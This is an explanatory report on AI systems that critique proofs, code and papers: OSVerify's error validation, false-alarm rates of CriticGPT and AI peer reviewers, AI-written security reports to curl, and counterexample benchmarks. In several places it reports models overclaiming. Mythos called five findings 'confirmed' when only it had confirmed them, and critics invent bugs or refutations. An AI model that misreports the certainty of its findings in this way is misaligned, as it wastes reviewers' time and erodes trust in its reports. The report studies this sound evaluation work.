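3. The validator receives the problem, the full solution and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is substantial, minor or not real.
4. The validator repeats this judgement, usually 16 times. The error's score is the share of votes that call it substantial.
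5. The solution receives the highest score of any of its alleged errors. If that score reaches a chosen threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution.

Only the highest score counts because a single substantial error invalidates a solution. Under this rule, careless proposals are risky because each extra alleged error, like each extra attempt at a witness, raises the chance of a false alarm. The validator therefore has to be considerably more accurate on single errors than the whole system needs to be on solutions.

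Naik and colleagues suspected that a model grading line by line can object to a step that the rest of the argument justifies. Keeping the full solution in view is meant to avoid this.

### Does the narrower question get better answers?

Nie and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgement on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to 20 research problems. Human reviewers had judged 35 of the solutions valid and 59 invalid. Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b vote 15 times on each whole solution and 15 times on each alleged error.

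They summarised the results with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of faulty items caught against the share of sound items wrongly rejected as the threshold for rejection changes. A looser threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item receives a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

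The same model was much better at telling a substantial error from a minor or imaginary one (area 0.90) than at telling an invalid solution from a valid one (area 0.68).

The two figures were measured on different items, though. One is based on 94 solutions with human labels. The other is based on alleged errors suggested by the proposer, some of which may have been obviously wrong and so easy to dismiss. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled those alleged errors, so the validator could be marked correct for making the same mistakes as Astra. The difference between 0.68 and 0.90 fits the idea that single errors are easier to judge, but it probably isn't an exact measure of how much easier.

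A better test is whether OSVerify improves decisions about whole solutions. Nie and colleagues limited the share of valid solutions that a method could reject, and measured how many invalid ones it rejected within that limit. They call the rejection of a valid solution a false negative, but this report calls it a false alarm. For comparison, they had the same model judge each whole solution 16 times and rejected those with enough votes against them. The table gives the results with false alarms limited to 5%.

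| Model and benchmark | Invalid solutions rejected by voting | By OSVerify | By OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, *Hard2Verify* | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| gpt-5-mini, Putnam100 | 58.1% | 82.9% | not tested |
| gpt-5-mini, *Hard2Verify* | 82.9% | 85.7% | not tested |
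| gpt-5-mini, FirstProof-Eval | 42.6% | 60.0% | not tested |

OSVerify did better in all six comparisons, although the difference was small for gpt-5-mini on *Hard2Verify*. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose these fairly weak models to imitate cases where a problem is too hard for the critic to solve.

The Putnam100 figures may partly reflect critics responding to differences in style, because the valid solutions are official ones to problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition, while models wrote the invalid ones. In *Hard2Verify*, models wrote both kinds, and OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b still halved the share of invalid solutions that got through, from 30.8% to 15.3%.

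The sets are also small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions and *Hard2Verify* has 37, so a 5% limit allows only one false alarm in each. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for the table on the same solutions they used for testing, which inflates the results for both methods.

To imitate real use, the thresholds were also set on 100 other valid Putnam solutions and then applied to the test set. With a 5% target, no voting threshold met the target, so voting rejected nothing. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. With a 10% target, voting rejected 17 invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 47.

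### Why more votes don't close the gap

Asking the same model for more verdicts on the whole solution did not help much. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 16 to 64, gpt-oss-120b's rejection rate for invalid Putnam solutions fell from 41.4% to 39.7% at the 5% limit, and its rate on FirstProof-Eval stayed at 35.6%. Extra votes estimate more precisely how often the model would reject a solution, but they don't change its tendency to approve a particular kind of mistake.

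Pandit and colleagues similarly found that combining up to 16 quick judgements from a small open model barely improved its marking of steps, while letting it reason for longer helped a good deal. Naik and colleagues, in contrast, gained up to 9.1 percentage points of balanced accuracy by combining 12 judgements, but these came from eight different prompts. Asking different questions seems to help more than repeating the same one.

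OSVerify also uses more computation than a single verdict, so Nie and colleagues compared the methods using equal amounts of computation. With about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per solution and false alarms limited to 5%, voting rejected 41.4% of the invalid Putnam solutions, OSVerify 86.2%, and OSVerify with a trained validator 94.8%. OSVerify did at least as well as voting at every amount of computation they showed.

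The validator also helps with other ways of searching for errors. Nie and colleagues added it to two existing systems, one in which several models debate a solution and another that checks a proof block by block. On *Hard2Verify*, with the same 5% limit, the share of invalid solutions rejected rose from 78.8% to 84.6% for the debate system and from 89.6% to 94.4% for the block-by-block system.

### Training the validator

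The validator only has to judge whether one alleged error is real, so it can be trained directly on that task. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 1,687 examples, each with a problem, a solution and one alleged error, and rewarded the model when its ruling matched the label.

Labeling was simple for valid solutions, because they contain no substantial errors. Invalid solutions needed more care, because a critic can complain about the wrong thing in a faulty proof. Nie and colleagues gave an untrained validator the reference answer and kept an alleged error only if it was voted substantial at least three times out of five. When they instead counted every complaint about an invalid solution as correct, the trained validator rejected 84.8% of the invalid Putnam solutions rather than 89.6%. DeepSeekMath-V2's training also checks whether the issues its verifier reports are real.

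Training the validator helped most when Nie and colleagues allowed no false alarms. Under that condition, OSVerify with the untrained gpt-oss-120b rejected none of the invalid solutions on Putnam100, and with the trained validator it rejected 85.8%. On FirstProof-Eval, whose problems were not used in training, the rate rose from 50.4% to 57.8%.

Better validation could improve results only slightly on *Hard2Verify*, because the validator was already confirming nearly all the substantial errors it received. The proposer had become the weak point, and the validator can't confirm an error that the proposer misses. A solution that passes OSVerify may therefore still contain an error.

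### How many reviews does the filter save?

Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify for projects in which AI systems produce more candidate solutions than experts can read. Experts read only the candidates that pass, so a useful measure of cost is the number they have to read for each valid solution they find. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, r the share of invalid candidates that the filter rejects, and f the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. Then

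reviews per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f)).

The 1 stands for the valid solution itself, and the fraction counts the invalid candidates that the expert has to read along the way.

If 10% of 1,000 candidates are valid and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, 95 valid candidates remain. Based on the Putnam100 results for gpt-oss-120b, voting would let through about 554 of the 900 invalid candidates, so experts would read 649 in total, or about 6.8 for each valid solution. OSVerify would let through about 266 invalid candidates, reducing the number read per valid solution to 3.8. The trained validator would reduce it to about 2.0, compared with 10 if there were no filter.

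The savings grow when valid solutions are rarer. If 1% of the candidates are valid, experts have to read about 65 candidates per valid solution with voting, 32 with OSVerify and 12 with the trained validator.

Averaged over the three benchmarks, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b reduced reviews of invalid solutions by 46% compared with voting, and by 57% after training. On research-level problems alone, the reductions were smaller, at 34% and 41%. The formula assumes that every review takes the same effort and that the expert always reaches the right conclusion. But the invalid solutions that get past a good filter may take longer than average to recognize as invalid.

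### The validator is still a model

Checking an alleged error is a narrower task than judging a whole solution, but getting it right still depends on how well the validator understands the mathematics.

In the test with separately chosen thresholds, OSVerify at the 5% target rejected a solution only if the model judged the same alleged error substantial in all 16 votes. It still wrongly rejected two of the 50 official Putnam solutions. The votes are not independent because they come from one model, so a mistake that the model makes every time will appear in all 16.

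In the main experiments, the proposer and validator were also the same model. Given what Lu and colleagues found about models that judge their own work, a validator from another family might be less likely to accept the proposer's mistakes, but this is a guess. A weaker model ruling on a single claim may also defer to a confident critic instead of checking the claim.

Even careful human judgements of this kind can be wrong. The *Hard2Verify* labels took more than 500 hours and three rounds of review. Nie and colleagues re-examined them and changed five of the 42 "valid" labels to "invalid", and a human expert confirmed the changes.

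### Refuting a proof without refuting the theorem

One of the five relabelled solutions had an error that anyone can check with a sketch. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. An ant moves from corner to corner, each time choosing a rectangle and walking along one of its sides. The task is to prove that an ant going from the bottom left corner of the large rectangle to the top right must choose some rectangle at least twice.

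According to the solution, every cut inside the large rectangle has to run all the way across it. This is false for a square that is cut in half horizontally and then cut vertically only in the lower half. The vertical cut stops at the centre of the square, so it does not run all the way across. The division still obeys the rule about corners, because only the two lower rectangles have a corner at the centre, which lies in the middle of the upper rectangle's bottom side.

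This counterexample refutes the claim about cuts, and the proof fails because its later steps depend on that claim. But it doesn't refute the statement about the ant, because every route from the bottom left to the top right of this divided square still uses some rectangle twice. To refute that statement, a critic would need a permitted division and a route that uses each rectangle no more than once.

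A proof involves two claims, that the theorem is true and that the argument establishes it. A counterexample to the theorem refutes both. A counterexample to an intermediate claim, or a step that doesn't follow, shows only that the argument fails as written, and the author may be able to repair it. This distinction seldom matters for programs, because the disputed claim is usually that the program works, and a failing input refutes that.

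Nie and colleagues found this in practice when they ran OSVerify, now with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision, so the confirmed errors did not show that any main result was false.

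The eleven papers show why the validator has to judge whether an error matters as well as whether it exists, and why the first is harder to judge. Confirming that a step fails requires reading the step, while deciding whether the theorem still holds may require finding another proof. Because there are only eleven papers, all from one company, they can't show how often errors in proofs can be repaired.

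## How often do critics report faults that do not exist?

Experts confirmed the errors that OSVerify reported in OpenAI's eleven preprints. But critics also produce hallucinated refutations, which are confident arguments or examples against correct work that fail when checked. Some studies measure these with the false-alarm rate. Studies of critics that list individual faults more often report precision, the share of reported faults that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that the critic reports.

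A critic's false-alarm rate, the share of correct proofs it rejects, can differ a good deal from the share of its rejections that are wrong. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had a false-alarm rate of 21.6%, but only 33 of its 222 rejections (15%) were wrong, because it also rejected 189 faulty proofs. With fewer faulty proofs in the set, a larger share of its rejections would have been wrong even at the same false-alarm rate.

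### CriticGPT's invented bugs

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to help the people who rated ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT read a question and an answer, quoted passages from the answer and commented on what was wrong with each (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

The tests used two kinds of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code, described it as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. In one example, a function should return n separate empty lists, but the altered version, `[[]] * n`, repeats a single list n times. Anyone can confirm the bug by asking for two lists and adding an item to the first, because the item appears in both. The second kind was natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and a human rater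 had already caught. These were easier to find and usually less severe.

Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether each critique caught the known bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick or described a fake problem, and how good it was overall. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human reviewer's 62.8% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

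A critique can win such a comparison and still contain a fake problem. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than the human reviewers did. CriticGPT did so substantially less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its absolute rate "quite high". The raters agreed less often about whether a problem was fake than about whether a critique had caught the known bug, so the hallucination rate is less certain than the bug-catching rate.

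Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs and also contained more false claims. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues used a search method:

1. The critic has to begin by quoting a passage from the answer. It writes four versions of the quotation and comment.
2. A reward model, trained to predict human ratings of critiques, scores the versions and keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these with another quotation and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds the search has produced 28 critiques, 4 in the first round and 8 in each of the other three.
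4. The search returns the critique with the highest value of (reward model's score) + λ × (number of quoted passages).

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each.

Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete, edit or add to them, improved on every setting of the search. They often deleted some of the comments. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own but more than unaided reviewers' critiques, and they covered severe problems much more fully than the unaided critiques did.

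These reviewers could run the code, but contractors in another experiment could not. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and critiques from an early critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which had far less computing power to find the bugs than was used to produce the solutions. The contractors also had no way to test any evidence the critic gave them.

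CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, most of them unrelated to code, that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read the answer and the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic therefore found real problems that people had missed, but about three quarters of the problems it reported were false or too minor to matter much.

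### How accurate does a useful critic have to be?

Trębacz and colleagues prioritized reducing false alarms over finding every fault in OpenAI's deployed code reviewer. They write that CriticGPT's design suited simpler tasks than real code review. CriticGPT's successor can read the whole codebase and run code. In their tests, a GPT-5 reviewer with these abilities caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines, and dedicated training improved it further.

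They want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If p is the probability that a comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the harm from a false alarm, then a comment is worth making when

p·S − V − (1 − p)·F > 0, or equivalently p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose that a real bug would waste 60 minutes later on, that checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes by breaking the programmer's concentration. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. If it comes with a failing input that the programmer can test in one minute, the threshold falls to 9%. A critic that supplies such inputs can therefore be wrong more often and still be worth using, because its mistakes take less time to dismiss.

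Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code that OpenAI's own coding system had written. These rates are only a rough guide to how often the comments were correct, because someone may ignore a correct comment about a trivial matter or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one.

### Published papers

Estimates of precision for critics that read scientific papers range from 6% to more than 95%. Better models explain part of this range, and so do differences in the rules for deciding which reports are false.

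The lowest precision comes from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark called SPOT. The benchmark contains 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors. Its precision was 6.1%, so about 15 of every 16 errors it reported counted as false.

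SPOT treats its list of 91 errors as complete, so any other error a model reports counts as false even if it is real. Son and colleagues defend this rule with case studies in mathematics and materials science, in which experts examined every extra error o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported. They found only one that was real, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. But the case studies covered only a few papers, and the other papers may contain more unlisted errors.

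Some of the false reports looked well supported. In a materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. Both numbers are in the paper, so a checker who only confirmed the quotations would have accepted the report. But the first number is the acid's concentration in the final mixture, and the second is its concentration before mixing.

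The authors had withdrawn one of the mathematics papers because of a gap in its central arguments. Both models objected only to the one section that the gap didn't affect, and o3's objection, to a formula from the theory of modular forms, was a hallucination. A test that scored only verdicts would have credited both models with recognising a faulty paper.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured a much higher precision. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers and a second GPT-5 call to filter out false alarms. The researchers then checked all 316 mistakes the system reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 reports were false, nearly one per paper. The sample included only papers in which the system claimed at least one potentially substantive mistake, so the figure may not hold for other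 papers.

In the same study, the system reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 papers (99.2%), so the verdict that a paper contains a mistake would not help an editor decide which papers to examine. Most of the individual mistakes were minor, but for each one the system gave a location and a reason that a reader could check. It found only 60% of 90 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues had planted in their own papers.

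Most of the critics that Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did better still. They gave twelve AI reviewers recent preprints with no added errors, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Apart from two small open models, every system had fewer than 9% of its fault reports judged false in astrophysics, and six of nine stayed below 10% in machine learning. The other three, which were single models following long instructions, ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

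These percentages are probably too low. A model first discarded any criticism that seemed tentative or open to interpretation, and the remaining reports counted against a reviewer only if the automated judges found them clearly false.

Reports of mathematical errors were much less reliable than the rest. Across the stronger systems, the judging process classified 30% of these reports as false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues such as inconsistencies between sections. These results conflict with those of Bianchi and colleagues, who found only 53 false reports of any kind among the 316 they checked. Mathematical mistakes made up 54% of everything their system reported. If the 316 had the same mix, about 170 were mathematical, and at a 67% error rate about 114 of those would have been false.

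The difference may come from how the reports were judged. Bianchi and colleagues used human judges, who counted a typo in an equation as a mistake. Zubeldia and colleagues tested mathematical reports with computer algebra software, using a component of their own reviewer. That reviewer was one of the twelve systems compared.

Even a correctly measured rate of false reports can mislead. When GPT-5.5 received the longer instructions, its false reports on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but the false share rose from 9% to 13% because its total number of reports fell from 131 to 69. Most of the reports it stopped making were general comments, which were nearly always right.

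### Why recall is easier to measure

Researchers can measure recall by planting errors and counting how many the critic finds. Measuring precision requires an expert to check everything else the critic reports. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on 100 planted errors, states that recall can now be measured but precision cannot.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many known errors the tool found, but not how many of the other errors it reported were false. The tool, which authors tried before submitting to the STOC conference, found 26 of 29 known errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers from the SPOT benchmark. A single call to the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. Part of the improvement over SPOT's original results comes from a more lenient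 grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

Among authors who used the tool, only 55.8% of 124 respondents at STOC and 64.8% of 733 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. More than 90% of each group still found it mostly or very helpful. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. Jayaram and colleagues dealt with two other common problems, outdated knowledge and misread PDF files, by improving the tool's search and parsing. The false claims are harder to fix because they come from the model's reasoning.

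False reports also explain why running a critic many times isn't enough. Suppose each run reports 10 issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. A person would have to check about 100 issues from ten runs to find one. A concrete counterexample can shorten that work. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that revealed a fatal gap in the main theorem.

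### When the critic is right and the label is wrong

All these studies need someone to decide which work is correct, and some apparent false alarms are real errors that the human graders missed. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Their method rejects a proof if any of several checks finds an error. In its most effective form, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

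As expected, this strict rule appeared to raise more false alarms. On 1,000 olympiad solutions that people had graded, GPT-5-mini rejected 8.3% of the correct ones when it checked each solution once, and 15.0% with the stricter method. Huang and colleagues then reviewed samples of the solutions that GPT-5-mini and three other models had rejected but human graders had marked correct. They called an objection critical if it identified a serious error or a gap that would be hard to fill, minor if the author could easily fix the problem, and nonsense if the model had misunderstood the proof.

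| Model | Solutions reviewed | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms were critical errors and only 8 were nonsense, whereas nearly all were nonsense for the weakest model.

Correcting for graders' mistakes can greatly reduce the measured false-alarm rate. Of every 1,000 solutions that graders marked correct, GPT-5-mini would reject 150, an apparent false-alarm rate of 15%. If the 20 reviewed cases were typical, 75 of those 150 would contain critical errors, 45 would contain minor ones and 30 would contain none. The true false-alarm rate would then be 30 of the 925 solutions without a critical error, or 3.2%. It would be 8.1% if rejecting a solution for a minor error also counts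 as a false alarm.

A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, and the review checked only for faulty solutions that graders had marked correct. If graders had marked a correct solution faulty and a critic also rejected it, the benchmark would count that false alarm as a success.

Other work confirms that careful human review misses errors. Nie and colleagues changed five of the "valid" labels in *Hard2Verify* because reviewers had missed errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had translated into formal language and reviewed. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For seven more statements, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers checked these findings by hand.

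Experts sometimes reject errors that a critic reports. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the researchers examined 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The other three reports were wrong for the same reason. The judge had compared the proofs with a longer published one and objected to a case they left out, but the statement to be proved didn't include that case.

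### Security reports to the curl project

In practice, false reports take up the working time of the people who receive them. The curl project maintains data-transfer software with more than twenty billion installations, and it used to pay for reports of security flaws. During 2025, AI-written junk reports became so common that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, looked for ways to discourage them. According to the Linux news site LWN, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work either, since anyone could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

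In March, curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling security reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, but the team was confirming about 15–16% as vulnerabilities. That share was the same as or slightly higher than in 2024, before AI-written reports became common.

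When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But the payments had also ended, which removed one reason to send junk, so better tools may not be the whole explanation.

A critic can correctly identify a bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. Although only 15–16% of the reports were confirmed, many of the others described real bugs that had no effect on security. Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that the team received seven reports in one April week and confirmed one. He added that the rejected reports tended to concern ordinary bugs and, in several recent cases, unclear documentation.

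Better reports did not reduce the work. At a confirmation rate of 15.5%, the team must investigate between six and seven reports for each confirmed vulnerability, and the better reports are long and detailed. Stenberg later wrote that more than one report arrived per day on average, and that he spent almost all his days working through them. curl stopped accepting security reports on 1 July 2026 and planned to resume on 3 August, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026).

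*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model. The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with only one. Stenberg notes that only the model itself had confirmed the findings.

### Does a reproduction make a report more reliable?

A reproduction is an input or test case that makes the reported failure happen again, so maintainers do not have to work out whether the failure can occur. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. It asked competitors for inputs that proved a vulnerability existed, so that a claim did not have to rest on a persuasive description.

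Anthropic and Mozilla have applied the same idea by submitting model-found bugs with test cases that reproduce them. Machine Herald (2026) reports that Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 vulnerabilities patched in version 150 of the Firefox browser. These are real faults, but the count is not an acceptance rate because it leaves out any reports that Mozilla rejected.

Anthropic reports that independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 Mythos findings rated high or critical across open-source software. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. Only 1,094 (62.4%) kept a high or critical rating, so more than a quarter of the findings were real flaws that were less serious than claimed.

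The same model therefore had a success rate of 90.6% in Anthropic's count and one in five at curl. Five findings are too few for a reliable rate, and real vulnerabilities may be harder to find in curl because it is an old and heavily examined project. At curl, the maintainers also decided whether the behaviour violated their software's guarantees, while the assessors in Anthropic's count were mostly outside firms. Neither count separates findings that came with a reproduction from those that didn't, so the difference between the rates can't be used to measure how much a reproduction adds.

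The curl findings suggest one limit on what a test case could add. Three of the four findings that the team rejected described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation. A test case could have shown that the software behaves that way, but the maintainers would still have had to decide whether documented behaviour counts as a vulnerability.

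## How often can models produce a valid counterexample?

A test case can only strengthen a report if the critic finds one. Programming contests are convenient for measuring how often critics find one, because every problem has exact input rules and a known correct solution.

### Contest programs, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 Sinha and colleagues released REFUTE, a set of 324 subtly wrong programs from Codeforces, a contest website. They wanted programs whose faults a model could find only by reasoning about the code, so they filtered heavily:

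1. From 647 problems they removed 152 that accept several answers or require a special grader, and then 92 easy ones, whose faulty solutions tend to contain trivial slips. That left 403.
2. For each problem they picked one submission that gave a wrong answer, ignoring those that were only too slow. They preferred programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, and after that, programs that had passed many tests before failing.
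3. They had a model write a generator of random tests without seeing the faulty program. If a minute of random testing broke the program, they discarded it. This removed 58.
4. An expert removed another 21 programs whose authors had planted a trap, such as code that misbehaves only when one unlikely number appears in the input.

Each model received the problem and the faulty program, was told that the program was faulty, and had to write a script that printed one input. The input counted as a valid counterexample if it was legal and made the program fail.

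The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, produced valid counterexamples for 8.9% of the programs. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could solve about 49% of the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 produced valid counterexamples for up to 8.6% and could solve an estimated 44%. The solving rates are only estimates, but they are so much higher than the counterexample rates that the imprecision doesn't matter much.

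Showing o3-mini the correct solution raised its score only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so the main obstacle was not working out what the program should have done. Letting models run code helped R1 but not o3-mini. Sinha and colleagues also told the models to search systematically by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing it with the faulty program on random inputs. On average, 35% of these searches ended with an invalid counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's simple solution was wrong. A critic that tests its counterexamples against its own solution can therefore be confidently wrong, so both the critic and its reader need an independent checker.

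Sixteen months later the scores were much higher. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced UOJ-Bench, built from submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site. Users of the site can "hack" a program that has passed every test by submitting an input that breaks it. The benchmark's Easy set has 479 programs that fail the standard tests, and its Hard set has 1,046 that passed those tests but were later hacked. In a single try, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke 61.4% of the Easy set and 44.2% of the Hard set.

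Deng and colleagues tested newer models on the same two sets in October 2026, and added 600 faulty programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The added programs belong to a benchmark called USACO-Judge, which also contains 300 correct programs. GPT-5.5 produced valid counterexamples for 81.5% of all the faulty programs, the highest share of any model tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 75.7%.

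| Published | Faulty programs | Model | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | REFUTE | o3-mini (high) | 8.9% |
| June 2026 | UOJ-Bench Easy | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.4% |
| June 2026 | UOJ-Bench Hard | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.2% |
| October 2026 | UOJ-Bench Easy | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| October 2026 | UOJ-Bench Hard | GPT-5.5 | 77.0% |
| October 2026 | USACO-Judge, easier problems | GPT-5.5 | 90.7% |
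| October 2026 | USACO-Judge, harder problems | GPT-5.5 | 92.0% |

The 9% and 82% figures come from different tests. Unlike the other sets, REFUTE left out programs that random tests could break. It also contains only programs that give wrong answers, while UOJ-Bench and USACO-Judge include some that crash or run too slowly. The early and later models were never run on the same test, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from easier programs.

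Two narrower comparisons are safer. The first is between the June and October results for UOJ-Bench, which use the same programs. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that both teams tested under the same name, broke about 20% of the Hard set each time, so the rise from 44% to 77% on that set is probably real. The second uses the REFUTE programs that had passed every test before someone hacked them, which makes them similar to the Hard set. R1 and o3-mini broke only about 4% of these. Xu and colleagues count just 42 such programs, but even with so few, easier tests are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

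On UOJ-Bench, each of the eight models found counterexamples for a larger share of the faulty programs than the share of problems it solved. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 38.8% of the problems. GPT-5 solved 24.0% but found counterexamples for 51.8% of the faulty programs in the Easy set and 38.2% in the Hard set. The solving scores are lower partly because the problems included extra ones from the site's very difficult contests. Still, the early 2025 finding that models were much worse at breaking programs than at solving problems no longer looks like a general rule.

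### Trying many times

A critic with a sound checker can keep trying inputs until one exposes a bug. When Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview up to 100 tries at each of 100 programs from the Hard set, it found valid counterexamples for 93. For GPT-OSS-120B over ten tries, telling the model why its previous attempt had failed was hardly better than having it start over.

Many of the surviving programs had faults that only a very specific input would trigger. Others made random choices as they ran, so even expert programmers would struggle to construct an input that reliably breaks them.

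Xu and colleagues estimate that heavy repeated sampling costs roughly $1 per problem. A site that receives about 100,000 submissions a year would spend $100,000 on it, compared with less than $500 for running ordinary tests. The output from a single GPT-5.5 attempt cost about 29 cents at the October prices that Deng and colleagues used.

Repeated sampling also revealed previously unknown faults. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs with full scores and no known failing input, and GPT-OSS-120B found failing inputs for more than 10% of them. They chose problems with a long history of successful hacks, so the share among ordinary accepted programs is probably lower. If the model had only called these programs faulty, hundreds of its verdicts would have counted as false alarms on a benchmark that relied on the site's labels, but the failing inputs showed that those labels were wrong.

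### Saying "faulty" and showing it

The October results measure a critic's verdicts separately from its counterexamples, because each model had to decide whether the program was faulty before it submitted an input. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, called 86.9% of the programs in the Easy set faulty but found failing inputs for only 16.7% of them.

Every program in that set is faulty, so the critic's 86.9% accuracy is just the share of programs it rejects. A critic that answered "faulty" every time, without reading any code, would score 100%.

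USACO-Judge reveals this because a third of its programs are correct, so always answering "faulty" is right only about 67% of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts on USACO-Judge's easier problems.

| Critic | Easy set: called faulty | Easy set: broken | USACO-Judge, easier problems: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "faulty", submits no input | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
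| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 86.9% | 16.7% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, able to run code | 71.8% | 41.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 85.0% | 77.0% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 91.9% | 78.7% | 94.4% |

The small Qwen model without tools scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the Easy set's verdicts, but Opus broke more than four times as many programs. When the same Qwen model could run code, it broke more than twice as many programs as before and its verdicts on the mixed set improved greatly, yet its verdict score on the Easy set fell by 15 percentage points. The score fell because the model rejected fewer programs without good reason, and the Easy set contains only faulty programs, so every rejection counts as correct.

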